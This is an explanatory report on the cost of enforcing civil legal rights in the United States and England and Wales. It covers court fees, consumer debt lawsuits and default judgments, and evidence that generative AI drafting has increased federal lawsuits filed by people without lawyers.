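# When being legally right does not protect people: cheap AI-driven attacks and the cost of civil enforcement

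## What does it cost to enforce a legal right?

Civil law deals with disputes between private parties, such as those over unpaid wages, a deposit that a landlord kept, or a bill for goods that never came. The state finds criminal offenders and pays to prosecute them, but in civil law the person who suffered the harm mostly has to start the case, prove it and collect the money. A person who receives an unfounded claim has to answer it or lose. Research on access to justice and the economics of litigation starts from the problem that even a clear legal right gives its holder little protection if it costs more to enforce than it is worth.

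Generative AI, software that writes text on request, can draft a court complaint, a demand letter or a fraudulent invoice for almost nothing, but the recipient still has to read it, work out whether it has merit and respond. In this report, an attack is any act that imposes a loss or a legal cost on someone who is in the right, such as an unfounded lawsuit or a fraud that the victim must sue to remedy. An attack need not be malicious, since a bad claim costs the defendant just as much when the plaintiff sincerely believes in it. Enforcement parity is the condition in which a person in the right can answer each attack for less than the attack would cost them, even when attacks multiply. A tenant who gives up a day's pay to defeat one false claim for $1,500 loses less than she would have by not contesting it, but she might lose her job if she had to answer ten such claims in a month.

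### The path of a civil case

A case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what happened, which law makes it wrong and what the plaintiff wants. In a federal court, the complaint must also show why that court has power to hear the dispute. Shah and Levy (2026) explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that either the case must involve federal law or the parties must come from different states and have more than $75,000 in dispute. Federal judges also ask whether the alleged facts are plausible, while most state courts accept a plain notice of what the dispute is about. State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation. An ordinary $1,500 dispute goes to a state court, often a small claims court, which has a simplified procedure for disputes below a fixed sum.

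The plaintiff pays a fee to file. In federal court the fee was $405 from December 2023, made up of $350 plus a $55 administrative charge (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Court Fee Schedule*, 2023). The Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body, raised that charge to $61 from 1 December 2026, so the total is now $411 (*Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*). Plaintiffs who have a judge's permission to sue without paying because they are poor do not owe the administrative charge (U.S. Courts, *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule*).

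According to Shah and Levy, the old $405 federal filing fee was about double the median state-court fee. State fees vary a good deal. The Superior Court of California's *Statewide Civil Fee Schedule* (2026) lists filing fees for an ordinary suit of $225 for claims up to $10,000, $370 for claims up to $35,000 and $435 above that. New York's main trial court charges $210 to open a case and another $95 when a party first asks for a judge to be assigned, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Filing Fees*.

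Small claims courts are far cheaper. A $1,500 claim costs $20 to file in New York's district courts (New York State Unified Court System, *Fees*) and $40.84, including postage, in South Dakota (South Dakota Unified Judicial System, *Small Claims Filing Fees*, 2026). In California it costs $30, plus $15 if the clerk mails the claim to the defendant.

That mailing is one form of service, the formal delivery of the papers to the defendant, which the plaintiff has to arrange and pay for. The defendant then has a short period (21 days in an ordinary federal case) to file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation. If the defendant doesn't answer, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a judgment for the plaintiff made without testing the claim.

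The fees at this step favor the plaintiff in California's ordinary civil courts. Unless she qualifies for a waiver, a defendant pays $225 to answer a claim of up to $10,000, the same amount the plaintiff paid to sue. The plaintiff pays nothing to request a default judgment. So a defendant with a perfect answer to a $1,500 claim pays 15% of the amount in dispute to file it. California's small claims courts, however, charge a defendant nothing to appear and tell her side.

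If the defendant does answer, the expensive stage begins. Each side can file motions, which are requests for a ruling, and can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California charges $60 for an ordinary motion and $500 for a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Summary judgment is one of the main ways to end a weak suit early, but the filing fee alone is a third of a $1,500 claim. The parties can settle at any point. If they don't, a judge or jury decides the case at trial.

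If the loser does not pay a judgment, the winner has to find assets and seize them. In California, a court order that makes the debtor answer questions about his property costs $60, and a writ of execution, which lets a sheriff take that property, costs $40 plus the sheriff's charges. Court fees for a $1,500 small claim that goes through all these steps total $145. The winner can usually add the fees to the debt, but that is worth little if the debtor is judgment-proof, meaning he has no assets to collect.

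Once a litigant hires a lawyer, court fees are a small part of the bill. In the United States, each side pays its own lawyer whoever wins, which is known as the American rule. Yonathan Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* gives the usual estimates: lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, and common disputes cost between $2,754 and $6,370. A large company that litigates a commercial case to the end pays outside lawyers roughly $2 million.

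Anyone may instead go to court without a lawyer (pro se). This saves the lawyer's fee but takes time, and Shah and Levy note that self-represented litigants do worse than people with lawyers, even in the same kind of case in the same court. Some of that gap could come from lawyers declining weak cases, so it may overstate how much a lawyer helps.

### Two decisions

A plaintiff sues if the chance of winning times the award exceeds the cost of suing. A defendant fights if the loss she expects to avoid exceeds the cost of the defence. If the alternative is to pay the claim in full, that loss is the sum claimed times her chance of winning.

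In a hypothetical dispute over $1,500, a lawyer would charge either side $1,500 to see the case through, while AI can draft the plaintiff's papers for $20. The lawyer's fee is, if anything, low, since $1,500 buys about five hours at the average rate. The plaintiff has either a good claim with a 90% chance of success or a bad claim with a 10% chance.

| Chance of winning | Expected award | Value of suing with a lawyer | Value of suing with AI drafting |
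| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $1,350 | −$150 | +$1,330 |
| 10% | $150 | −$1,350 | +$130 |

Neither plaintiff should sue if it means paying a lawyer $1,500 to pursue a $1,500 claim, since even a certain win only breaks even. The plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning is very probably in the right but would still lose $150 on average. With AI, suing costs $20, so the break-even chance of winning drops to about 1.3% and nearly any claim that isn't hopeless becomes worth filing. The saving adds the same $1,480 to the expected value of each lawsuit.

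A defendant who hires a lawyer to fight the 10% claim pays $1,500 and still has a one-in-ten chance of owing another $1,500, so her expected loss is $1,650. Paying the demand costs $1,500. If a lawyer is her only way to defend, she does better to pay, even though she is 90% likely to be in the right. Lawyers use the term "nuisance suit" for a weak claim brought because the defendant will pay something to avoid the cost of defending it.

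Enforcement parity thus fails for both honest plaintiffs and honest defendants when both sides need lawyers. Cheap drafting restores it for the plaintiff but makes things worse for the defendant, because a person with a 10% chance of winning who would not have sued before now has a reason to.

This crude example gives the AI-assisted plaintiff the same odds as one with a lawyer, which is generous because self-represented people tend to fare worse. But even if the good claim's chance of success fell from 90% to 50% without a lawyer, suing would still be worth $730. The example also leaves out the value of the plaintiff's evenings and lost workdays, which may be the largest cost that AI doesn't remove.

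Court fees are missing too, and they matter for the bad claim. California's $45 for a mailed small claim cuts its value from $130 to $85. If the winner could not recover the fees, the $225 fee for an ordinary suit would take the value to minus $95, and the federal fee would take it to minus $281. Once drafting costs $20, the filing fee is the plaintiff's main remaining out-of-pocket cost, and a demand letter has no filing fee.

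### Why frequent litigants come out ahead

The two rules treat every lawsuit as if neither party will go to court again, which is often false for one side. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), still the standard account of this difference, the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who go to court rarely, and repeat players, who litigate the same kind of case many times and so spread their costs. A spouse in a divorce or a person hurt in a car crash is typically a one-shotter, while an insurer, a debt collector or a large landlord is a repeat player. A one-shotter's dispute tends to be either too big to treat as routine or too small to justify the cost of a remedy, whereas a repeat player can absorb the loss of any particular case.

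Galanter argues that repeat players have several advantages. They expect further disputes, so they write contracts and keep records with those disputes in mind. They have specialist lawyers on hand and know the clerks. They can take a larger risk in one case to get a better average result over hundreds, while a one-shotter with a great deal at stake has to guard against the worst outcome. They can also try to shape the rules by lobbying, settling cases that might set a bad precedent, and pressing those that might set a good one.

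Drafting costs less per case when the same forms are used many times. Suppose (again only for illustration) that a debt collector pays a lawyer $15,000 for one set of forms and files them in 1,000 cases. The drafting costs $15 a case. An individual who pays $20 for AI now pays close to that, so a one-shotter can get a low drafting cost that used to require filing many cases.

Reputation is harder to transfer. A company that faces the 10% claim also loses $150 on that claim alone by fighting instead of paying. It may fight anyway, because word that it pays would bring more claims. Galanter counted a credible reputation for fighting among the repeat player's strengths. The one-shotter has no future claimants to deter and so no reason to take the loss, and a plaintiff can work that out in advance.

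Galanter subtitled the paper *Speculations on the Limits of Legal Change* and offered the scheme as conjectures based on the studies then in print. He claimed that repeat players and the rich overlap heavily, not that every repeat player is rich. He concluded that better rules alone would do little for one-shotters who lack the means to use them, and that organising them into groups able to act as repeat players would do more.

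Technology may have widened the gap between large firms and individuals for a time. Arbel discusses an argument by Nora and David Freeman Engstrom that large firms have automated their litigation while individuals still work with "analog tools". Their main example is debt collection, where many defendants have a defence but cannot afford to present it, and so lose by default. Arbel thinks the claim is too strong because most litigants already use the internet to find and file things, and he suspects that AI is now removing whatever advantage automation gave large firms.

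### Problems that never reach a lawyer

If the arithmetic is roughly right, many sound claims should never be filed. Surveys do find a very large number of legal problems that go unresolved. The most recent national figures come from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the nonprofit that Congress created in 1974 to fund civil legal aid for the poor. Low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to its *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The 92% is from a survey of about 5,000 adults for LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). The figure in LSC's *2017 Justice Gap Report* (2017) was 86%, but the two may not be strictly comparable because the later one covers only problems that affected people substantially.

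Legal aid offices turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, because they lack the money to serve them. Of the people they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or brief service. The Indiana Citizen, reporting on the same budget request, says 3.7 million people a year approach legal aid offices and at least 17 million low-income people with a legal need will not.

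Middle-class people make up 52% of American adults and almost certainly would not get a free lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026). Yet a Harris Poll in the Legal Services Corporation's *A Message from Our Chairman* found that 56% of Americans wrongly believe they have a right to a free lawyer in every civil matter if they cannot afford one. In the same poll, 59% of people who had a civil legal issue in the past three years had not sought an attorney's help.

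The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur found that people take only 14% of their civil justice problems to a court or hearing body, a figure that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Achieving Civil Justice* repeats. Sandefur's *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (2014) found that people looked for help outside their family and friends, from a lawyer or anyone else, in about 22% of situations. Arbel cites an estimate of 120 million unresolved legal problems a year but warns that such estimates are notoriously unreliable. Survey respondents also describe their own problems, and nobody checks whether they would have won.

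Cost is only part of the reason people don't seek legal help. Among low-income people who did not seek help for some problem, 46% gave cost as a reason, and the rest gave only other reasons. Separately, 53% of low-income Americans doubt that they could find a lawyer they could afford. Law360's *Stripping The False Premises From Civil Justice Problems* points out that a simple will or a contract review costs a few hundred dollars and that most Americans don't buy those either. Arbel offers an explanation based on an older sociological model. Before a person can sue, she has to see what happened as an injury, hold someone responsible for it, and demand something from them, and many people drop out before the price of a lawyer comes up. His example is a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid $300. She had a claim for breach of contract, but in everyday terms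 she had been "stiffed".

A chatbot can help with those early steps as well as with the drafting, so Arbel expects at least as many new claims as the surveys of unmet need suggest. He also points out that the same obstacles have kept out abusive suits. As the obstacles fall, he expects more of both, and he doubts that anyone can confidently predict the net effect.

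## Who wins in small claims and debt courts, and who gets paid?

State courts in the United States were receiving cheap claims in bulk long before generative AI. The most common kind is the consumer debt suit, in which a company sues a person over an unpaid credit card balance, medical bill or loan. Companies filed up to 4.7 million of these suits in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs*. The company nearly always has a lawyer, and the person being sued almost never does. Many defendants owe the full amount claimed, but others owe less or nothing, or never had the account. A judge who hears only from the company has little chance of telling these cases apart.

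### From a bought account to a smaller paycheck

A debt suit often starts when a bank gives up on an account and sells it, along with many others, to a debt buyer. The debt buyer pays a fraction of what the customers owe and then tries to collect the full amount. The price is sometimes less than one cent on the dollar, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts*. The buyer gets a data file of names, addresses, balances and dates, often with few of the documents behind them. Debt buyers acquired $6 billion of debt in 1993 and $98 billion in 2013.

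The buyer then passes accounts to a collection law firm, which repeatedly files much the same complaint with the names and sums changed. Rosenbloom (2026), in *The Pervasive and Troubling Use of Coverage Attorneys in Assembly-Line Litigation*, interviewed judges, clerks and lawyers about this work in Massachusetts. One former collection lawyer described firms that file hundreds of cases across the state with only a few attorneys on staff. Employees who are not lawyers do much of the remaining work.

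Rough arithmetic shows why these suits can be profitable. Suppose a buyer pays $15 for a $1,500 account, or 1 cent on the dollar. Its share of a lawyer's standard forms might cost another $15, and California charges $225 to file. The buyer has then spent $255, not counting delivery of the papers or any lawyer's time in court. Across many such suits, it breaks even if it collects 17% of what it claims. On $500 accounts, it needs 49%. Where the court adds the filing fee to the debt, these figures fall to about 15% and 34%.

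Next the buyer has to notify the defendant. In many places the plaintiff can do this by first-class mail to the last known address, without checking that the address is right. Some process servers, the people who deliver court papers, have sworn to deliveries they never made. Lawyers call this "sewer service", and it has led to enforcement actions in California, Illinois and New York. *Debt-Collection Lawsuits Are Roaring Back* (Elstein, 2018) describes Esther Roman, a 60-year-old home health worker in Brooklyn who noticed that her $300 weekly paycheck was $27.99 short. More than ten years earlier, a process server had taken the papers to the wrong address and falsely reported that a "Mr. Roman" had accepted them.

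Most defendants do nothing. Some never hear about the case. Others don't recognise the name of the debt buyer, can't take a day off work, or see no point in arguing about money they don't have. The evidence on how many people fall into each group is thin. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial with the Boston Municipal Court, in which defendants who received mail from the court took part in their cases at twice the rate of those who received none. So at least some of the defendants who do nothing would respond if somebody told them clearly what was happening.

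Answering a debt suit can also be expensive. California's small claims courts are free for defendants, but most debt suits aren't filed there. Johnson Raba (2023) explains in *One-Sided Litigation* that the state generally keeps plaintiffs with lawyers out of small claims court, so even a very small debt suit goes on the ordinary docket, where the defendant has to file formal papers and pay a fee of $225 or more unless it is waived. Johnson Raba studied 2.2 million California debt cases from 2009 to 2020. Consumers took part in fewer than 10% of them, and the creditor obtained a judgment in 57%.

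If the defendant doesn't answer, the plaintiff asks for a default judgment. Any hearing tends to be short. In July 2025, a reporter for the Boston broadcaster GBH News watched a lawyer in the Brighton courthouse ask for $5,822.42 and then try to show a document on his phone to the clerk magistrate, who acts as the judge in Massachusetts small claims. The lawyer had no printed papers and could give no details of the debt. The magistrate told him he should have come prepared, but granted the judgment.

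That lawyer was probably a coverage attorney, a stand-in whom the collection firm pays to appear for the day. A legal aid lawyer told Rosenbloom that she deals with one 99% of the time she is in small claims court, and a former coverage attorney told GBH News that they can have as many as 70 cases in a day. Using them is another way to spread the cost of a lawyer over many cases, but the person who speaks for the plaintiff often knows little more than the defendant's name and the amount claimed.

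Defendants who do turn up often meet this lawyer before they meet the magistrate. Cohlette Carlino, a single mother of three whom Rosenbloom describes, went to court in Lynn, Massachusetts, in 2024 over a $1,063 credit card debt. She didn't know where the debt came from, but signed an agreement saying she owed all of it because she thought she had to settle. In another case, a man who owed over $4,000 offered to pay half the monthly amount the coverage attorney proposed. The attorney had no authority to accept, so the man went home without knowing whether he would have to come back.

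A creditor with a judgment can take money directly from wages and bank accounts. Federal law caps wage garnishment for these debts at 25% of a paycheck, and some states set a lower limit. Creditors were garnishing the wages of about 1% of American workers in 2019, according to payroll data summarised by The Journalist's Resource. The deductions lasted about five months and took around 11% of gross pay. Bank accounts often have less protection. In Missouri, collectors garnished 13,000 accounts in 2012 and emptied more than 7,500 of them.

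Judgments also grow with fees and interest. Maryland courts ordered debt defendants to pay $2,811 in principal on average, and fees and interest added another $512. A woman in Washington State lost a case over a $9,861 medical debt in 2014, paid about $8,500 over the next five years, and still owed about $8,500, mostly because the state sets interest on judgments at 12%. Someone who never owed the money but doesn't answer the complaint can therefore end up owing much more than the original claim.

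### What a default judgment can hide

In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant is the main check on the plaintiff's facts. Judges mostly do not investigate the facts themselves, so errors the defendant doesn't point out tend to end up in the judgment.

The amount claimed in a debt suit may be wrong. Lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center and Harvard brought a class action against a Massachusetts collection business over how it described its debts. According to Brattle's *Pro Bono*, an account by the consulting firm that worked for the plaintiffs, the "principal" the business sued for included undisclosed interest. It then charged interest on that figure, so people paid interest on interest. The court found the practice unfair and deceptive. A consumer could have spotted it in her own case only by comparing the complaint with old statements, which she might no longer have.

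The defendant may be the wrong person. Debts can change hands several times, people share names, and identity thieves open accounts in other people's names. A debt buyer several sales away from the bank may know no more than the defendant does about who owes the money. If the defendant doesn't respond, perhaps because she has never heard of the company and assumes the letter is a scam, the court treats the debt as hers.

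The debt may also be too old to sue over. Every state sets a deadline for suing, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island. In most states the court will not apply the deadline unless the defendant points out that it has passed, and a person without a lawyer may not know that it exists. Some states have started to require proof of the debt before a default judgment, though courts don't always check it.

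Nobody knows what share of default judgments contain errors like these. A high default rate isn't good evidence of errors, since people who owe the full amount have little reason to contest the case. In Utah, 53% of defendants with a lawyer won their debt cases between 2015 and 2017, compared with 19% of those without, according to a study of 165,000 cases cited by Pew Charitable Trusts. This suggests that a fair number of debt suits would fail if someone checked them. The 53% can't be applied to all debt suits, though, because people with a good defence are probably more likely to look for a lawyer, and lawyers are more likely to take them on.

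Pew's 2020 review found that more than 70% of debt suits ended in default in the places with data, but several more recent figures are lower. These lower figures come from the Massachusetts Trial Court's *Small Claims and Civil Consumer Debt Actions* (2024), GBH News (2026) on newer data from the same courts, and the Debt Collection Lab's *St Louis County*, a page of court data on the Missouri county.

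| Place | Cases | Share ending in default judgment | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | Debt buyers' suits, filed 2006–2008 | About 80% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Washington State superior court | Debt buyers' suits, 2012–2016 | Over 80% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Five Colorado counties | Debt buyers' suits, filed 2013–2015 | 71% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Massachusetts | All consumer debt cases resolved in 2023 | 48% | Massachusetts Trial Court |
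| Massachusetts | All consumer debt cases, 2025 | 56% | GBH News |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | Debt suits, July 2022 to March 2025 | 40.1% | Debt Collection Lab |

The first three rows cover only debt buyers, whose names defendants are least likely to recognise. The others include original creditors such as banks and the local sewer district, which was the second-largest filer in St. Louis County. The 2023 Massachusetts figure leaves out default judgments that a court later cancelled. It also leaves out agreements like Carlino's, which count as another kind of judgment although nobody tested the claim there either. Some of the St. Louis suits may still have been open when the researchers counted. So the table can't show whether defaults have become rarer nationally. Within Massachusetts, the rate has recently gone up.

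The lack of lawyers is more consistent. In Massachusetts, 97% of the debt cases that ended in 2023 had at least one defendant without a lawyer, and in St. Louis County 95% of defendants had no lawyer. About half of the Massachusetts cases with a self-represented defendant ended in default, compared with about a fifth of the others.

### More suits since 2022, and AI's part in them

Debt suits fell during the pandemic, when public aid and lenient terms from lenders kept many borrowers out of court. They have since risen well above pre-pandemic levels in some places. January Advisors, a consulting firm that analyses court records, found that debt filings in 2025 were 198% of their 2019 total in St. Louis County and 168% in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* reports these findings, along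 with record filings in Alabama.

In Massachusetts, companies filed about 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, up from 92,000 in 2023. Nine filers brought 77% of the 2025 cases, according to the Massachusetts Trial Court (2026). The largest, the debt buyer LVNV Funding, filed 11,511 cases in 2023 and 31,545 in 2025. In the four states where January Advisors could count filings by company, LVNV made 23% of all 2025 filings and filed nearly five times as many suits as in 2019.

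It is much less clear how much AI has to do with this. The case for a connection comes mostly from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that does research for state courts. It found that contract cases, which include debt suits, rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other kinds of civil case did not rise in the same way. Diane Robinson, a researcher there, told Law360 that nothing in the economy seemed to explain the difference, which left generative AI as a possibility (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*). She also told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts of debt complaints. But courts don't ask how a plaintiff wrote a complaint, so the NCSC can't track AI use.

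There is good reason to doubt that AI explains most of the rise. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to account for much of that year's 21% increase. The pandemic had also pushed filings down, so some rebound was likely anyway. January Advisors points to several causes, including the end of pandemic aid and record consumer debt, according to a Juneau Independent story on Alaska's surge in debt suits. In Massachusetts, the debt buyer Cavalry SPV filed 36% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2023, while LVNV nearly tripled its filings. That looks more like firms making different business decisions than all adopting a technology at once.

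Templates and cheap software were evidently enough for mass filing two decades before chatbots. Debt collectors in Massachusetts filed 575,000 suits between 2000 and 2005, or about 96,000 a year, according to a Boston Globe investigation that Rosenbloom cites. Companies filed about 95,000 there in 2019, though the methods of counting may differ.

David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studies debt cases, told The New York Times (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026) that debt buyers can now analyse large batches of old accounts more easily and so make money on smaller balances, because "the marginal cost has gone down". This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on generative AI. In the $1,500 example, free drafting would save the buyer $15 out of $255. Better predictions of who will pay could matter far more, since the buyer could avoid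 the $225 filing fee on accounts it is unlikely to collect. A firm that once needed to collect 49% on its $500 accounts might reach that rate by suing only the people most likely to have a steady wage.

If smaller debts became worth suing over, creditors would sue people who previously got only letters and phone calls. That would matter far more to defendants than which program produced the complaint. The small claims figures from England and Wales show some sign of such a shift, though for a different kind of claim.

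### When an individual sues

Kansas opened the first small claims court in 1912, and every other state followed. These courts were meant for ordinary people whose disputes were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. But in Massachusetts, companies suing individuals filed 85% of small claims cases in 2023, up from 82% in 2019. The other 15% included tenants seeking deposits and customers seeking refunds. The split is approximate because the court sorted the parties by their names, and it may be different in states like California that handle most debt suits outside small claims court.

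American court statistics are rarely detailed enough to show how often those individuals win. In 2018, Pew found that 38 states gave no count of debt suits in their annual reports, and only two published any figures on default judgments in those suits. The rules do imply that individual plaintiffs also benefit when defendants don't respond. If a landlord ignores a tenant's claim for a $1,500 deposit, the tenant gets a default judgment, just as a debt buyer would.

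England and Wales have better figures, though they too mix individuals with companies. The county court, which hears most civil claims there, received 1,938,000 claims in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). That year, defendants contested 279,000 claims, and the courts held 54,000 trials and gave 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them by default. Claimants are therefore likely to get some kind of judgment, mostly because few defendants respond. In the last quarter, the claimant alone had a lawyer in 41% of contested claims, and the defendant alone had one in 3%.

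Much of the recent growth in claims seems to come from companies rather than individuals with a grievance. The county court received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that the ministry thinks parking charges on private land are the likely reason. Claims for less than £500 rose 21% in a year to 245,000. This rise in small claims fits Engstrom's argument, but parking companies have other reasons to sue more, and the figures don't isolate the effect of software.

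An individual whose opponent contests the claim has to wait. The median wait for small claims that reached trial was 36 weeks in the last quarter of 2025 and 41 weeks in April to June 2026. The mean was 48.5 weeks, about nine weeks longer than just before the pandemic. These figures exclude cases that settle, including those settled in the mediation that courts now build into claims of up to £10,000.

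Courts may also have trouble keeping up with contested claims. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims in April to June 2026, up 15% in a year, while the number of trials fell 10% to 12,000. Trials happen long after defences are filed, and mediation probably ends some cases that would once have gone to a judge, so one quarter is weak evidence that courts are falling behind. But if the pattern lasts, honest claimants with real disputes would wait behind a much larger volume of routine claims.

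### Collecting the money

A judgment orders the defendant to pay, but the winner still has to enforce it. In 2015, a senior judge, Lord Justice Briggs, called enforcement a "seriously weak" part of the civil courts' service in England and Wales. The Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on those courts, concluded in *Enforcement* (2025) that it still was.

Its main complaint is delay. The county court is short of money, so winners wait for hearings, then for written orders, then for a bailiff, the officer who can take the debtor's goods and sell them. People who gave evidence mostly praised the bailiffs themselves. High Court officers are faster, but they can't enforce debts that fall under consumer credit law, such as credit card balances, or judgments under £600, so someone who wins £400 from a dishonest trader has to rely on the slower service.

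Nobody seems to publish the share of judgments that get paid, which is the figure that matters most to a plaintiff. County courts issued 134,000 warrants for bailiffs to seize goods in 2025, or about one for every nine judgments, but that ratio is a poor guide to payment. Some debtors pay without a warrant, some winners use the High Court or have money taken from the debtor's wages, and others give up. A winner also has six years to act, and the number of warrants fell 37% in 2025 mainly because bulk creditors asked for fewer. The Council does quote a recovery rate from the enforcement industry's trade association, which says its members have recovered £2 billion of council tax since the pandemic, 21% of what would otherwise have stayed unpaid. But council tax is a local tax, and the officials who pursue it have powers that the winner of a private claim lacks.

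The Council also had no data on how many debtors could pay but choose not to. Its impression, from the evidence people sent in, was that most debtors have several debts and can't pay them all. Some individuals and small businesses did describe opponents who had plenty of money but had decided not to pay. More determined enforcement works against debtors who can pay but achieves very little against those who can't, and a winner usually can't tell which kind she is dealing with. The Council therefore wants the government to bring into force a part of a 2007 law that would let creditors learn about a debtor's finances from government departments. Its larger proposal is a single digital court for enforcing all judgments.

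In Sweden and Finland, a state agency collects private debts as well as public ones. In France, regulated legal professionals do this work and charge fees. The Council's witnesses showed little interest in either system, and the Council left both for later study.

In the United States, limits on garnishment that protect poor defendants from debt buyers can also make it harder for individuals to collect what they win in court. Four states generally bar creditors from taking wages to pay consumer debts, and 14 now automatically protect $1,000 in a bank account. These protections are sensible for someone like Roman, but they also mean that a plaintiff who wins against a person with a modest wage and little in the bank may never be paid, however strong the case.

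The Council observes that a company that buys a book of debts knows some will stay unpaid, while an individual may need one particular payment to remain solvent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all judgments are worthless. The debt buyer in the $1,500 example would still do very well, since it needed to collect only 17%. A tenant with a 90% chance of winning her $1,500 deposit would expect $675 instead of $1,350, which is still far more than the cost of an AI-drafted claim. But she has only one claim, so there is a 55% chance that she gets nothing after paying the fees and perhaps waiting most of a year.

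## How far has AI increased lawsuits by people without lawyers?

Federal courts record whether each side had a lawyer, and their records show that the yearly number of suits by people without one has roughly doubled since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI is probably a large part of the reason, but nobody has measured how large. Household debt also rose and federal agencies cut back their enforcement in the same years, and some of the new plaintiffs without lawyers might otherwise have hired one.

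### Two flat decades, then a climb

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at MIT and the University of Southern California, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004. They left out prisoners' cases, which follow their own rules, and mass litigation over defective products and the like, which can distort the figures. In fiscal 2020, for example, a single Florida district received 196,000 such mass litigation cases from people without lawyers.

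In the remaining cases the pro se share stayed near 11% until fiscal 2022. It was 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The courts received 41,490 pro se cases in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise in about 2.8 million cases, counting only plaintiffs without lawyers, who brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Compared with the trend in earlier quarters, their share showed no statistically significant jump at the release date, but its growth sped up from 0.08 to 3 percentage points a year. It reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. This is roughly the pattern AI would produce, because people take up a new tool gradually, but any other cause that grew steadily after 2022 would produce it too.

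The most detailed critique of Shah and Levy, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), correctly objects that filings were already rising in 2021, but that rise was a recovery. In the case-level database that Shah and Levy also use, which gives somewhat higher shares, the pro se share fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and rose to 19.9% by 2025.

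A better objection is that hard times have sent people to court without lawyers before. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that pro se filings in federal court rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law puts the increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, and says the pro se share rose from 10% to 14%. But Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the share barely moved.

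These figures can't all describe the same thing. Pro se filings rose 52% in the two years to fiscal 2025. If the recession added only 13% in six years, it is a poor precedent for that rise. If it added 42% in four, economic trouble alone can produce a rise of similar size, although that took a far deeper downturn. The two critiques may not be independent. The Georgetown Law piece links to its author's earlier post on Justice Tech Download, which appears to be Tashea's newsletter, and both make the point about AI in almost the same words.

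### More plaintiffs, fewer defendants

The hardship these critics have in mind is mainly debt. American households owed $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, and Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found that cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year in fiscal 2015–2022 to 3,896 in 2025. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one rose from 19,705 to 39,167.

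Creditors mostly sue in state courts, so the federal figures are a poor measure of how many people are being sued over debts, and debt suits can't explain the federal increase. Hardship could still create plaintiffs, such as people who lose a job or a house and sue the employer or the lender. But the share of pro se plaintiffs whose filing fee was waived because they were poor fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it, according to Cohen-Sasson, and it should have risen if hardship were the main cause. If those rates are applied to the paper's filing counts, plaintiffs without a waiver account for about three-quarters of the growth. This is decent evidence against the hardship explanation, though someone who can pay the $405 fee may still be far from able to pay a lawyer.

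Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, is one of these better-off plaintiffs. He told Law360 that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the case. He and his son then used AI to draft and file the discrimination complaints themselves in early 2025. Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Without AI he would quite possibly have given up, but nobody can know that for certain, even in his case.

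Other plaintiffs may have used AI to replace a lawyer they would otherwise have hired, in which case the people they sued would have faced a lawsuit anyway. Shah and Levy leave open whether the new plaintiffs switched in this way or would otherwise have stayed out of court. The number of cases brought with lawyers stayed roughly constant, so if some people did drop their lawyers, new represented cases must have replaced theirs. Cohen-Sasson's figures are more consistent with switching. Filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637 a quarter, a drop almost half as large as the rise of 2,271 in pro se filings. But the paper looked for signs of displacement in two large categories, and in one the decline had begun before ChatGPT, while in the other represented filings rose. So some of the new plaintiffs probably did drop their lawyers, but likely only a minority.

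### Where the growth is

Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to predict which kinds of case should grow. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or do nothing. She hires a lawyer if the better result she expects and the effort she saves are together worth more than the fee. AI makes filing alone easier and may improve her papers, so a lawyer becomes worth somewhat less to her. Some people who would only just have chosen to hire a lawyer now file alone, and some who would have done nothing now file. Shah and Levy expect the biggest effect in the kinds of case where many people were already going without a lawyer.

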